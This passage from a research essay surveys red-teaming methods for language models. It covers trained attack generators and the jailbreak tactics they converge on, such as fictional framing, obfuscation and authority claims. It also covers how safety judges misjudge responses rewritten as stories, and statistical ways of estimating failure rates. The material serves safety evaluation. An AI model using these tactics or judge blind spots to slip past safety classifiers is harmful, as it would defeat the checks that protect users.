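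Some decline in the spread of attacks still seems clear. On 22 to 24 of the 25 usable requests, attacks from the final checkpoint were less spread out than those from before training. Spread also fell by about a third on the 96 training requests. The experiment doesn't show whether training against a changing defender caused this, because no run kept the defender fixed.

### The tactics that disappeared

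The mix of tactics also changed. Tava assigned each successful attack to the closest of seven written descriptions of tactics. Hypothetical or fictional framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while requests to put the content in another format, such as a translation or code, fell from 53% to 16%. The labels come from the same encoder as the measure of spread, and no person checked them.

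Obfuscation, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, and claims of authority fell from 0.7% to almost nothing. In the running example, these two families cover three of the target model's five faults. A pool of 1,000 successful attacks from the end of training would contain about one obfuscated prompt and probably no claims of authority. These tactics may have been rare because they seldom worked on Phi-4-mini, but they might work on another target.

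Filtering out near duplicates would not restore the missing tactics. At the last checkpoint, 13–21% of attacks were near duplicates (similarity above 0.95) of another attack on the same request, up from 0–5% before training. A filter at that threshold would therefore keep most attacks, even though many might use the same basic trick.

An embedding-based diversity rule might not detect the problem either. Tava measured spread among attacks on one request, but a pool that covers many requests can vary widely in topic even when the attacks are similar. ART could then choose prompts about weapons, fraud and hacking that all use the same fictional framing.

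Combining prompts from several training runs, or from early and late in one run, should help. By the end of the first run, 79% of its successes used hypothetical framing, while the third run's successes were spread more evenly across four families. Adding prompts from an untrained model or from people would also give ART more kinds of attack to choose from, although many of those prompts might fail.

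Trained attackers also change what prompt selection can improve. If more than half of the prompts in a pool cause failures, even a random suite finds its first failure almost immediately, so ART can help only by finding a larger number of distinct faults.

### Rewarding novelty

Researchers can train the generator to write more varied prompts instead of selecting from a finished pool, for example by giving an extra reward to attacks unlike earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues tested a version of this called curiosity. They counted four distinct attacks on average with it and three without it, but the success rate fell from 92% to 37%. Curiosity was only a baseline in their comparison, so a better-tuned version might do more.

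A novelty reward can also produce prompts that vary in wording but little in topic. In an example from *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a method called CALM scored 0.21 for variety of wording, while a method without a diversity reward scored 0.15. But most of CALM's prompts were about assassins, and it scored 0.01 for topic diversity, compared with 0.02 for the other method.

RedTopic adds a reward for topic diversity, using embeddings from a safety classifier that groups texts by kind of harm. Its score in the same example was 0.14. In a separate check, prompts that shared a template but covered several topics scored between 0.11 and 0.15 on this measure, while prompts on one topic with many templates scored only 0.03 to 0.05. The measure reflects differences in topic, as intended, but largely does not reflect differences in tactic.

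In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler method that needs no new reward. They give the generator an ordinary instruction for half of the prompts. For the other half, they include an earlier successful prompt in the instruction and ask for a different topic. They also remove near copies from the attacker's training data. They treat success, diversity and resemblance to real users' requests as competing aims, since relying on one strong tactic raises success but lowers diversity.

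### Filling a grid with attacks

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) builds variety into the search with a quality-diversity archive, a grid of harm categories and attack styles. Each cell keeps the most effective prompt found so far for its category and style. A language model alters stored prompts to fill more cells or improve the prompts already there. The method compares a new prompt only with the one in the same cell, so one very successful tactic can't displace all the others.

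QDRT, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a similar grid to train four attack models at once and assigns each a share of the 11 styles. An attack model gets a high reward only if its prompt succeeds and matches the requested harm and style.

The researchers measured the share of the 154 cells that each method filled. They also added up the highest harm score in each cell, where a score of 1 means the judge was certain the response was unsafe. The table gives the range of results across three target models.

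| Method | Cells filled | Total harm score (maximum 154) |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40–66% | 32–60 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 58–68% | 64–81 |
| Flow-based sampler | 74–80% | 77–101 |
| QDRT | 96–98% | 94–130 |

A filled cell doesn't always contain a successful attack. On Gemma-2-9B, QDRT filled 98% of the cells, but the average harm score in the filled cells was only about 0.62. The grid, like ASTRAL's, has no styles for ciphers, other languages or requests split into pieces.

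### Sampling in proportion to success

A flow-based sampler, or GFlowNet, learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose only two attacks are possible, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. A model trained purely to maximise reward would always write the first. A flow-based sampler should write it two thirds of the time and the second attack the rest of the time.

To do this exactly, the sampler needs the total reward of all possible attacks, which is impossible to calculate for text. The usual method estimates the total during training, but errors in the estimate can make the model collapse onto a few attacks. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. For attacks x and y, with probabilities P and rewards R, they minimise

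(log [P(x) / P(y)] − log [R(x) / R(y)])²

The total cancels out because it affects both attacks equally. The method, Stable-GFlowNet, also ignores pairs of attacks whose rewards are almost equal, since the difference may be noise. It gives no reward for gibberish.

The table compares attackers that each wrote 1,024 attacks against a small target model. The number of distinct attacks is the number of groups among the successful attacks, and the last column is a separate diversity score based on embeddings.

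| Method | Success rate | Distinct attacks | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no training | 3% | 21 | 0.72 |
| Jailbreak-R1, a larger attack model | 7% | 75 | 0.80 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 94% | 18 | 0.33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 | 0.48 |

Stable-GFlowNet found the most distinct attacks, but two much less successful methods had higher diversity scores. Almost all of Jailbreak-R1's successful attacks were distinct, while Stable-GFlowNet produced about seven successes for each distinct attack. An evaluator who wants to find many weaknesses with one batch would still prefer Stable-GFlowNet, although its prompts are more alike on average.

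Stable-GFlowNet also came first under two other ways of grouping the attacks, but its margin varied widely. In one comparison, it had 107 groups to Jailbreak-R1's 78 with the original method, 88 to 78 with another, and 81 to 8 with a third that counts only dense clusters. Its lead over the standard GFlowNet was large in every case.

Selecting prompts for diversity can still help with a pool like this, so it can complement training for diversity. If the pool's 134 groups were equal in size, a random suite of 100 prompts would include about 93 successes from about 69 groups. A rule that took each prompt from a new group could cover about 93 groups. Real groups are probably unequal in size, which would reduce the number a random suite covers.

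### When a method is scored on its own objective

Wang and colleagues trained QDRT to fill a grid and then measured how much of the grid it filled. Ding and colleagues rewarded topic diversity and then reported how diverse the topics were. These results show that training achieved its objective, and the success rates show how much attack success was lost in doing so. They don't show that the method exposes more weaknesses, because prompts in two different cells may expose the same weakness and prompts in a single cell may expose several.

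Wang and colleagues checked whether QDRT had overfitted to the model that labelled attack styles by relabelling the prompts with a different model, not used in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, QDRT's total harm score fell from 102 to 96, but its lead over the flow-based sampler rose slightly, from 22 to 24.5. The lead therefore doesn't depend on one labeller, though it still depends on the choice of categories. Prompts written for Gemma-2-9B also filled more of the grid than those of rival methods when used on five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat.

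Stable-GFlowNet has less of this problem. During training, it stores past successes only if they differ enough from each other, but the standard GFlowNet uses a similar store, so that rule is unlikely to explain why Stable-GFlowNet found 134 distinct attacks and the standard GFlowNet found 18.

Kwon and colleagues also compared the methods without using distance. They trained each copy of the target model to refuse one method's attacks, then attacked it with the other methods. The copy trained on the standard GFlowNet's attacks still failed on 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's. The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed on only 0.03% of the standard GFlowNet's and on less than 1% of any other method's. This suggests that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cover most of the weaknesses that the other methods exploit.

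Training on more varied attacks may also have made the target refuse more requests in general. Its score on a knowledge test barely changed, but such a test does not measure whether the target refuses more harmless requests that resemble attacks.

The advantage was smaller on a larger model. The attackers had trained against a target with 1.5 billion parameters. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Stable-GFlowNet found 90 distinct attacks on average, and simple prompting with examples found 78. Results varied enough between runs that this difference could be due to chance.

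### Different wording, same behaviour

Two prompts can use different words and still make a model do the same thing. This is easiest to see with AI agents, which act by calling tools such as email or a web browser. Two prompts that ask an agent to send a friend different private details may produce the same sequence of calls.

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, used these sequences to measure the variety of safety tests. They generated 30 tests for each combination of an agent and a type of risk, with 16 agents and four risks for each. GPT-5 identified the expected sequence of tool calls for every test. The average number of distinct sequences depended on how the generator worked:

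- It was 15.6 when the generator wrote each test directly and independently.
- It was 18.3 when the generator first listed specific harms and then wrote independent tests for each.
- It was 28.4 when the generator also saw its earlier tests for the same harm and had to write something different.

When the generator wrote tests independently, about 12 of the 30 therefore repeated behaviour already tested, and showing it the earlier tests eliminated most of these repeats. Generating tests this way resembles ART because each new test depends on the earlier ones, but the generator can write a test the pool lacks, while ART can only choose from the pool.

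The method again scored well on what it was told to vary, and the count depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the tests. It also beat Agent-SafetyBench by 28.4 sequences to 5.8, but Agent-SafetyBench is a much smaller, fixed set of tests. With equal numbers of tests, the scores were 6.6 and 5.8, though neither could be much higher because that comparison allowed fewer than seven tests per combination. A more direct comparison would count the distinct failures each set causes when the agents run it.

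For chatbots, an evaluator can compare behaviour across models. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines two benchmark items as redundant in text if they mean similar things, and redundant in ranking if they put models in a similar order. An evaluator with results from earlier models could similarly look for red-team prompts that succeed against the same models, even if their wording differs. This doesn't require access to a model's internals, but a new target may have weaknesses that earlier models lacked.

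### Do the failures lie close together?

ART works best when failures form a few compact regions. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked for such regions by having a language model rate how indirectly each prompt makes its request and how much authority the user claims. They divided the square formed by these two scales into 625 cells. They then spent 15,000 queries on each target, altering stored prompts and keeping the most harmful result in every cell. They counted a cell as failing if its harm score was above 0.5.

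| Target model | Cells filled | Failing cells | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | One region covering almost the whole map |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | Fragments mixed with safe cells |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | No failing region |

None of these maps shows the rare, compact failure region that suits ART. If nearly everything fails, as on Llama-3-8B, any selection rule quickly finds a failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, small changes in framing could turn a failing cell into a safe one, so a passing prompt is weaker evidence about its neighbours. The result for GPT-5-Mini depends heavily on the cutoff. Its highest score was exactly 0.5 and its average was 0.47, so most of the map would have counted as failing with a cutoff of 0.4.

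The maps probably make failures look more connected than they are. A cell counts as failing if the search found one bad prompt there, even if many others were harmless. Half of the alterations moved an existing prompt along one of the two scales, so neighbouring cells may contain versions of the same attack. The maps also don't separate prompts by topic, so prompts about different harms can share a cell.

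Generated pools are misleading in a similar way. If an attacker repeats a successful trick hundreds of times, the failures will cluster in embedding space because of how the attacker writes. The clustering doesn't show how far the target's weakness extends beyond those prompts.

Prompts that also work on models they weren't developed on give some evidence that models share weaknesses. Diao and colleagues selected 820 prompts that a trained verifier predicted would work on all six of the small models used in development. These prompts succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other attacks were far more model-specific. One method that disguises requests as code succeeded 87% of the time on a DeepSeek model and 2% on Llama 3 70B. But a prompt can work on many models even if small changes would stop it from working, so these results don't show that model failures are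 contiguous.

An evaluator with labelled results from an earlier version of the target could check more directly whether the distance carries information about failures. After removing near copies, the evaluator would find the nearest neighbour of each failing prompt and count how many of these neighbours also fail. In the running example, about 4% would fail by chance, so a much higher share would mean that the distance is informative.

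Even then, ART would gain little if the failing regions were small. Suppose half of the failing prompts have a nearest neighbour that also fails. The nearest neighbour of a passing prompt would then fail about 2% of the time. After 50 passing tests, avoiding the nearest neighbour of each would raise the failure rate among the remaining prompts only from 4.2% to 4.3%. If the 2% rate applied to the ten nearest neighbours of each test, and these groups did not overlap, avoiding them all would raise the failure rate among the remaining prompts to 6.7%.

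## What happens when nobody knows for certain which responses are failures?

An unreliable judge can make one selection rule look far better than another even when both expose the same number of failures. Failures are rare in many safety evaluations, so a small rise in the false alarm rate can add more false alarms than there are real failures in the suite. Diverse prompts could cause such a rise if they produce responses unlike those the judge was trained on. People can check the responses a judge flags, but they often disagree about which ones are failures.

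### Why safety has no reliable oracle

Testers face the oracle problem when they can't easily tell whether an output is correct. Chen, Leung and Mak avoided it in their original ART experiment by comparing each faulty program with the unmodified version. A safety evaluator has no correct version of the model to compare with.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) took 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which developers describe how their models behave. A harmful answer contradicts a claim that the model refuses harmful requests, but it is consistent with another claim, that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". An existing set of safety prompts could test 17 of the claims, and checking for a refusal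 was the right test for only nine of those 17.

Judges make mistakes even when the standard is clear. The target model adds more uncertainty, because it may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time.

### Experts disagree about which responses are harmful

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models to people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed scales. The researchers measured reliability with a score that is close to 1 when ratings mostly reflect differences between the responses, and close to 0 when they mostly reflect differences between raters and random error. Across eight scales, the score ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below 0.40, a common minimum. Responses about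 suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

Much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists consistently applying different standards. One gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for making the limits of AI clear, and explained in an interview that a good response had to remind users they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help, so an average of their ratings would not reflect either psychiatrist's judgment.

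The reliability scores may make the disagreement look worse than it was. Ratings typically differed from the average by about half a point on a five-point scale, and reliability scores of this kind are low when most responses are of similar quality. Three psychiatrists are also too few to represent the profession.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated why 123 people disagreed when rating the same 350 conversations. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had asked for something harmful, although their task was to rate the model's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that mistake. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, a response the rating policy neither clearly allowed nor forbade. Groups of raters also seemed to have different priorities, and a majority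 vote hides such differences.

Leaving out the responses that raters disagree on can change a measured failure rate considerably. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 responses. Their average kappa was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The harm rate was 17.5% among the responses they agreed on. A fifth rater settled the disputes and judged 40% of those responses harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

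Prompts can be as hard to classify as responses. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for people rating the harmfulness of prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. If a diverse suite contains more borderline cases like these, its advantage over a random suite may depend on whose standard the evaluator adopts.

### How often judges are wrong

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model then rewrote the responses as stories without changing their content. People gave the rewritten responses the same labels as the originals, but the judges often did not. The table shows the share of harmful responses each judge missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged.

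| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, story | Falsely flagged, original | Falsely flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage comes from 50 responses, so a single response changes it by two points. The increases in missed failures for the first two judges are much larger than that. In the running example, the model's answers to the 25 failing fiction prompts may well be stories. If so, the HarmBench classifier would miss about nine of them at its miss rate for stories, compared with three at its original rate. An unfamiliar style can therefore hide the most common fault in the pool as well as produce false alarms.

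The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers used five kinds of attack on four open models, starting from 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. On average, these judges were right less than 60% of the time. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the type of harm.

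The comparison with a coin flip describes how judges perform on difficult cases. People labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, so the sample left out nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge should find easy. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the judges' error rates over a whole suite.

Judges look more accurate when checked on random samples. In a study of tests for AI agents, Zhou and colleagues compared a judge's verdicts with their own on 100 randomly chosen runs, and the verdicts matched on 94.

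When failures are rare, automatic judges can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the responses they flag. Moshood and colleagues rewrote 97 harmful requests and ran the resulting 1,836 prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases where a model refused the original request but complied with a rewritten one. People confirmed 19 of these, or 6.1%. In the others, the rewriting had removed the harmful intent, the model had not really complied, or both. If each prompt went to both models, the judges flagged about 8.5% of all responses, and people confirmed only about 0.5% as failures.

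### An apparent gain of 73% from nothing

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 randomly chosen prompts, and the target model fails on 2% of them, or four. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of real failures, and it falsely flags 5% of harmless responses. On average, it flags

200 × 0.02 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 3.6 + 9.8 = 13.4 responses.

This judge is right about 95% of the time, but only 27% of its flags are real failures.

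Suppose the evaluator instead chooses 200 diverse prompts, which cause the same number of failures. The judge wrongly flags more of the responses because they are unusual, and its false positive rate rises to 10%. It now flags 3.6 real failures and 19.6 acceptable responses, for a total of 23.2. The diverse suite appears to find 73% more failures than the random suite, but both find the same number of real failures.

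The size of this false gain depends on how common failures are. In the table, both suites have the same true failure rate, and only the false positive rate differs.

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | All flags, random suite (5% false positives) | All flags, diverse suite (10% false positives) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 10.9 | 20.8 | 92% |
| 2% | 3.6 | 13.4 | 23.2 | 73% |
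| 10% | 18 | 27 | 36 | 33% |
| 20% | 36 | 44 | 52 | 18% |
| 50% | 90 | 95 | 100 | 5% |

Judge error matters much more for well-protected models, which rarely fail, than for weakly protected models, which fail often.

The judge's errors can also hide a real gain. If the diverse prompts double the true failure rate to 4% and the judge's error rates stay the same, it flags 7.2 real failures and 9.6 harmless responses, 16.8 in all. That is only 25% more flags than before, despite twice as many real failures. If the judge is also worse at recognizing the new failures because of their style, and its sensitivity on this suite falls to 60%, the total is 14.4 and the apparent gain is 7%.

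The number of flags alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. A total of 23.2 flags could come from a true failure rate of 2% with more false positives, or from a true rate of 7.8%, nearly four times as high, with the original error rates. Repeating the comparison on more suites wouldn't help, because the false gain would appear each time and look more certain.

Counting distinct faults may make the problem worse. If the evaluator groups flagged responses by similarity, false alarms from a diverse suite will probably scatter into many small groups, each of which would look like a new fault.

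The rise from 5% to 10% is hypothetical. No published study seems to have measured a judge's error rates separately on diverse and random suites. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the story style lowered the false positive rate for three judges and raised it for one, so judge error could bias the comparison towards either suite.

### When verdicts steer the selection

Random selection, ART with a full reference set, and selection by a coverage criterion all ignore the model's responses, so they choose the same prompts whatever the judge decides. Judge errors therefore distort only the suite's score. If the evaluator later gets a better judge or changes the safety policy, they can judge the old responses again and the comparison will still be fair.

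Other rules use each verdict to choose the next prompt, so early mistakes affect later choices. Suppose an evaluator judges 50 prompts, then spends the rest of the budget on prompts similar to those flagged. With the judge and failure rate above, the first 50 produce on average 0.9 real failures and 2.5 false alarms. Nearly three quarters of the follow-up prompts would then resemble ones that were wrongly flagged. If something about those prompts caused the errors, the judge will probably flag similar prompts too, and the search will appear to be finding real failures.

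Missed failures can cause the opposite problem. With a selective reference set, a missed failure counts as a pass, so ART selects later prompts far from a weakness that needed more testing.

Attacks that improve through feedback face the same risk. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they refined their prompts, one of them guided by a judge's verdicts. People did not find the later responses consistently more harmful than the earlier ones. An evaluator who uses feedback should at least score the final suite with a different judge, although this helps only if the two judges make different mistakes.

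### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

A model that complies with a prompt only occasionally may pass a single test. If it fails on a proportion ρ of its responses to a prompt, the chance of at least one failure in k independent responses is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

If ρ is 2%, one response exposes the failure 2% of the time, five responses expose it 10% of the time, and 50 responses expose it 64% of the time.

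Each extra response to the same prompt leaves less of the budget for other prompts. Suppose an evaluator can judge 200 responses. The table gives the expected number of prompts with at least one failure under three assumptions. In each case, 2% of all responses are failures and the judge makes no mistakes.

| How the failures are spread | 200 prompts, 1 response each | 40 prompts, 5 responses each |
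|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| One prompt in 10 fails 20% of the time | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| One prompt in 50 always fails | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Using more prompts is never worse by this measure, because repeated responses to a prompt sometimes expose it twice. So the evaluator in the running example should start with one response to each of 100 prompts.

Running the same prompt several times makes more sense when prompts are scarce or expensive to write, or when the remaining prompts are near copies of those already run. It is also necessary for testing whether the model will ever comply with a particular request. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by running many prompts once and then rerunning those that produced a suspicious response.

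Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested one to five responses per prompt on four small models. Sampling more responses revealed more failures, and most of the increase came from the first few extra responses. They recommend about three per prompt as a compromise between coverage and the resources needed.

That recommendation may not apply to strongly protected models. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, three responses have a 3% chance of exposing the failure and five have a 4.9% chance, so each added response still helps almost as much as the first. The experiment also found few failures. Gemma, one of the better-protected models, produced only four with three responses per prompt. The experiment labelled responses using simple rules that checked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like content, and such rules mislabel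 some responses.

When one flagged response is enough to count a prompt as failing, sampling more responses makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. A prompt that never causes a failure would still count as failing 23% of the time with five responses, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

This probably affects some published results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. On one small model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by its precision, the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful, Best-of-N fell to last place. The correction is rough because it ignores failures the judge missed, but it shows how much the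 ranking depended on false alarms.

### Choosing varied responses to the same prompt

Diversity can also help an evaluator decide which responses to judge. Most responses to a harmful request are similar refusals, so judging dozens of them wastes effort. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a method for finding responses unlike the rest.

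To produce 16 responses, the method starts 1,024 and writes only the first 64 tokens (short pieces of text) of each. It keeps 256 that are different from each other and reasonably likely under the model, extends them, and repeats the process until 16 remain. It uses the target model's hidden states to measure how different the responses are.

The researchers ran 100 requests from each of four safety benchmarks on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a request as successful if any of its responses was unsafe. The table gives the average success rates.

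| Method | 16 responses judged | 64 responses judged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search, an older method | 43% | 61% |
| Varied responses | 83% | 96% |

With 64 responses, the new method came within 3% of the success rate from judging all 1,024 random responses, and sometimes exceeded it. It took 8–29% as long to run, depending on the model and the length of the responses. An evaluator would save the most on judging, since a person could read 16 responses to a request but not 1,024.

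The method scores sets of responses partly by average pairwise distance, which can be high even when the responses fall into only two groups. That weakness matters less here, because a set split between refusals and another kind of response may be exactly what the evaluator needs.

False alarms can't account for all the successes. On one combination of model and benchmark, 64 random responses per prompt produced a success rate of only 18%. If false positives were spread evenly over the prompts, the judge flagged at most about 0.3% of ordinary harmless responses. It may have flagged a larger share of unusual ones, though, and the new method selects unusual responses.

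Retraining provides some evidence that the failures were real. The researchers trained one model to avoid the unsafe responses that each method had found, then attacked it again with random sampling. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 36% after training on failures from random sampling, and to 24% after training on the more varied failures. A judge's errors could affect these figures too.

Hajra and colleagues deliberately left the judge's verdicts out of the selection. Favouring responses that the judge labels harmful would probably raise the success rate, but the method would then tend to miss failures that the judge can't detect.

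An outside tester couldn't use the method as it stands, because it needs the target's hidden states. The researchers suggest measuring distance with an open model instead, but they have not tested this. The tester would also need to stop and continue partial responses, which a closed model's interface may not allow.

### Having people check the verdicts

The simplest remedy for false positives is to have people read every flagged response. In the 200-prompt example, they would read about 13 responses from the random suite and 23 from the diverse one. They would find about 3.6 real failures in each, so the diverse suite's apparent gain would disappear. The readers should not know which suite a response came from, in case they expect one to do better.

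This assumes that the readers can apply the standard correctly and consistently. It also doesn't find failures that the judge missed. To look for those, the evaluator can have people read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed.

Such a sample has to be large when failures are rare. The judge passes about 177 of the 200 responses in the diverse suite. Suppose people read 50 of the passed responses and find no failures. There would be about a 5% chance of this result even if the judge had missed nine failures, which is more than twice as many as the suite is supposed to contain. A clean sample of 50 therefore offers little reassurance.

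The evaluator also has to check the judge's error rates separately on each suite, because rates measured on random prompts may not apply to diverse ones. Assuming they do would bring back the original problem.

### Using several judges

A panel of judges reduces errors if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote raises sensitivity to 97% and lowers the false positive rate to 0.7%. In the random suite, the panel would flag about 5.3 responses, of which 3.9 would be real failures. If all three always make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge.

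Real judges make overlapping but not identical mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of responses about drugs and weapons. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports cases in which nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label. When three judges were wrong about a response, the fourth usually was too, and one judge was right only 17% of the time. Adding judges therefore helps least on the responses that are hardest to judge.

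Agreement between judges is also easy to overstate. Two judges that each flag 5% of responses at random will agree 90.5% of the time, because both pass most responses. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. *AdversaBench* (2026) reports the same effect when most responses are failures. An evaluator who uses several judges should therefore report kappa or a similar measure, and have people check some of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputes.

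### Comparing responses to related prompts

Metamorphic testing checks whether a system's outputs are consistent with each other, which is possible even when nobody knows the correct output. The tester defines a relation between inputs and the relation that should then hold between outputs. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, this is

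Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the system. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the model should give both the same answer. If it doesn't, at least one of the answers is wrong.

In the running example, an evaluator can apply this idea by pairing each attack with a plain version of the same request. If the model refuses the plain request but complies when it appears in a short story, the difference suggests that fictional framing is the weakness. The evaluator only has to recognise whether the model complied, which is usually easier than rating how harmful a response is. Each plain request requires an extra response, though several attacks can share the same plain request.

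Consistency is a weak substitute for correctness. Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three language models on ordinary tasks such as answering questions and identifying sentiment. Of more than 560,000 tests, 18% violated the relation. The researchers read more than 900 of these violations and found that about 60% were real errors. In many of the others, the rewriting had changed the meaning of the input, or the program had compared the outputs incorrectly.

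The researchers also compared the results with known correct answers. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the check detected a violation. The check missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers because a model that makes a mistake on one input tends to make the same mistake on a similar one. In a safety evaluation, this kind of check would also miss a model that complies with a harmful request however the user words it.

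Random variation can also look like a violation, since the model might have complied with the plain request on another try. Repeating both prompts reduces this risk. Moshood and colleagues describe a model that refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when they changed the wording. It complied with the second prompt in all five runs, so that response wasn't due to chance.

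Some relations depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Translating a prompt shouldn't change whether the response is safe, but *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that verdicts on the same prompt often differed between English and South Asian languages. The model may be less safe in some languages, or the translation may have changed the request. The judge may also be less reliable in those languages, in which case the fault is in the judge rather than the target.

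## Can a suite chosen for diversity show how often a model fails?

The share of failures in a diverse suite does not estimate how often a model fails, because the suite contains different kinds of prompt in the wrong proportions. Correcting for this requires knowing how likely each prompt was to enter the suite. Adaptive random testing (ART) doesn't normally provide those probabilities, but random sampling within groups of similar prompts does. Even the corrected figure describes only the pool of candidate prompts, not the requests that users send.

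### The same suite, two different pools

Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts contains 900 near copies of a few attacks and 100 varied prompts. The target model fails on 1% of the near copies and 20% of the varied prompts. That makes 9 + 20 = 29 failures, so the pool's failure rate is 2.9%.

A diversity rule tends to avoid near copies, so it might pick 50 prompts from each group. On average, these would produce 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 failures, a rate of 10.5%. A larger suite doesn't fix this, because 100 prompts from each group would still give an average rate of 10.5%.

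The suite can also understate the pool's failure rate. Suppose the generator kept repeating an attack that works, so the model fails 20% of the time on the near copies and 1% of the time on the varied prompts. The pool's failure rate is now 18.1%, but the suite's is still 10.5%.

### Weighting the groups

The evaluator can recover the pool's rate by weighting each group by its size. If group h has Nₕ of the pool's N prompts, and a share p̂ₕ of the prompts drawn from it fail, the stratified estimate is

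p̂ = Σ (Nₕ / N) p̂ₕ

In the first pool, this gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If the evaluator draws nₕ prompts at random from each group, without repeats, the variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σ (Nₕ / N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ × (Nₕ − nₕ) / (Nₕ − 1)

where pₕ is the group's true failure rate. The last factor falls to zero when the evaluator runs the whole group. The table applies the formula to four ways of drawing 100 prompts from the first pool.

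| Draw | Near copies | Varied prompts | Expected failures | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole pool | about 90 | about 10 | 2.9 | 1.6 points |
| In proportion to group size | 90 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 points |
| Equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 1.3 points |
| Neyman allocation | 69 | 31 | 6.9 | 1.2 points |

Drawing equal numbers from each group finds more than three times as many failures as a random draw and also gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate. The two goals therefore don't have to conflict. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate by drawing from each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. It requires guessing the failure rates in advance, but a bad guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

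### Why ART leaves nothing to weight by

When prompts have unequal chances of selection, the evaluator can divide each failure by the probability πᵢ that its prompt enters the suite:

p̂ = (1 / N) Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

The sum covers the prompts in the suite, and zᵢ is 1 if the model fails on prompt i and 0 otherwise. For random draws within a group, πᵢ is nₕ / Nₕ. Under ART, πᵢ depends on the distances between all the prompts in the pool.

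With a full reference set, an evaluator could estimate each prompt's chance of selection by repeating the selection thousands of times. But a prompt in the middle of a dense group might rarely be selected except as the random first prompt, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A single failure on that prompt would then count as 1,000 failures and put the estimated failure rate at 100% or more. Such an estimate is right on average over many evaluations but useless in a single one.

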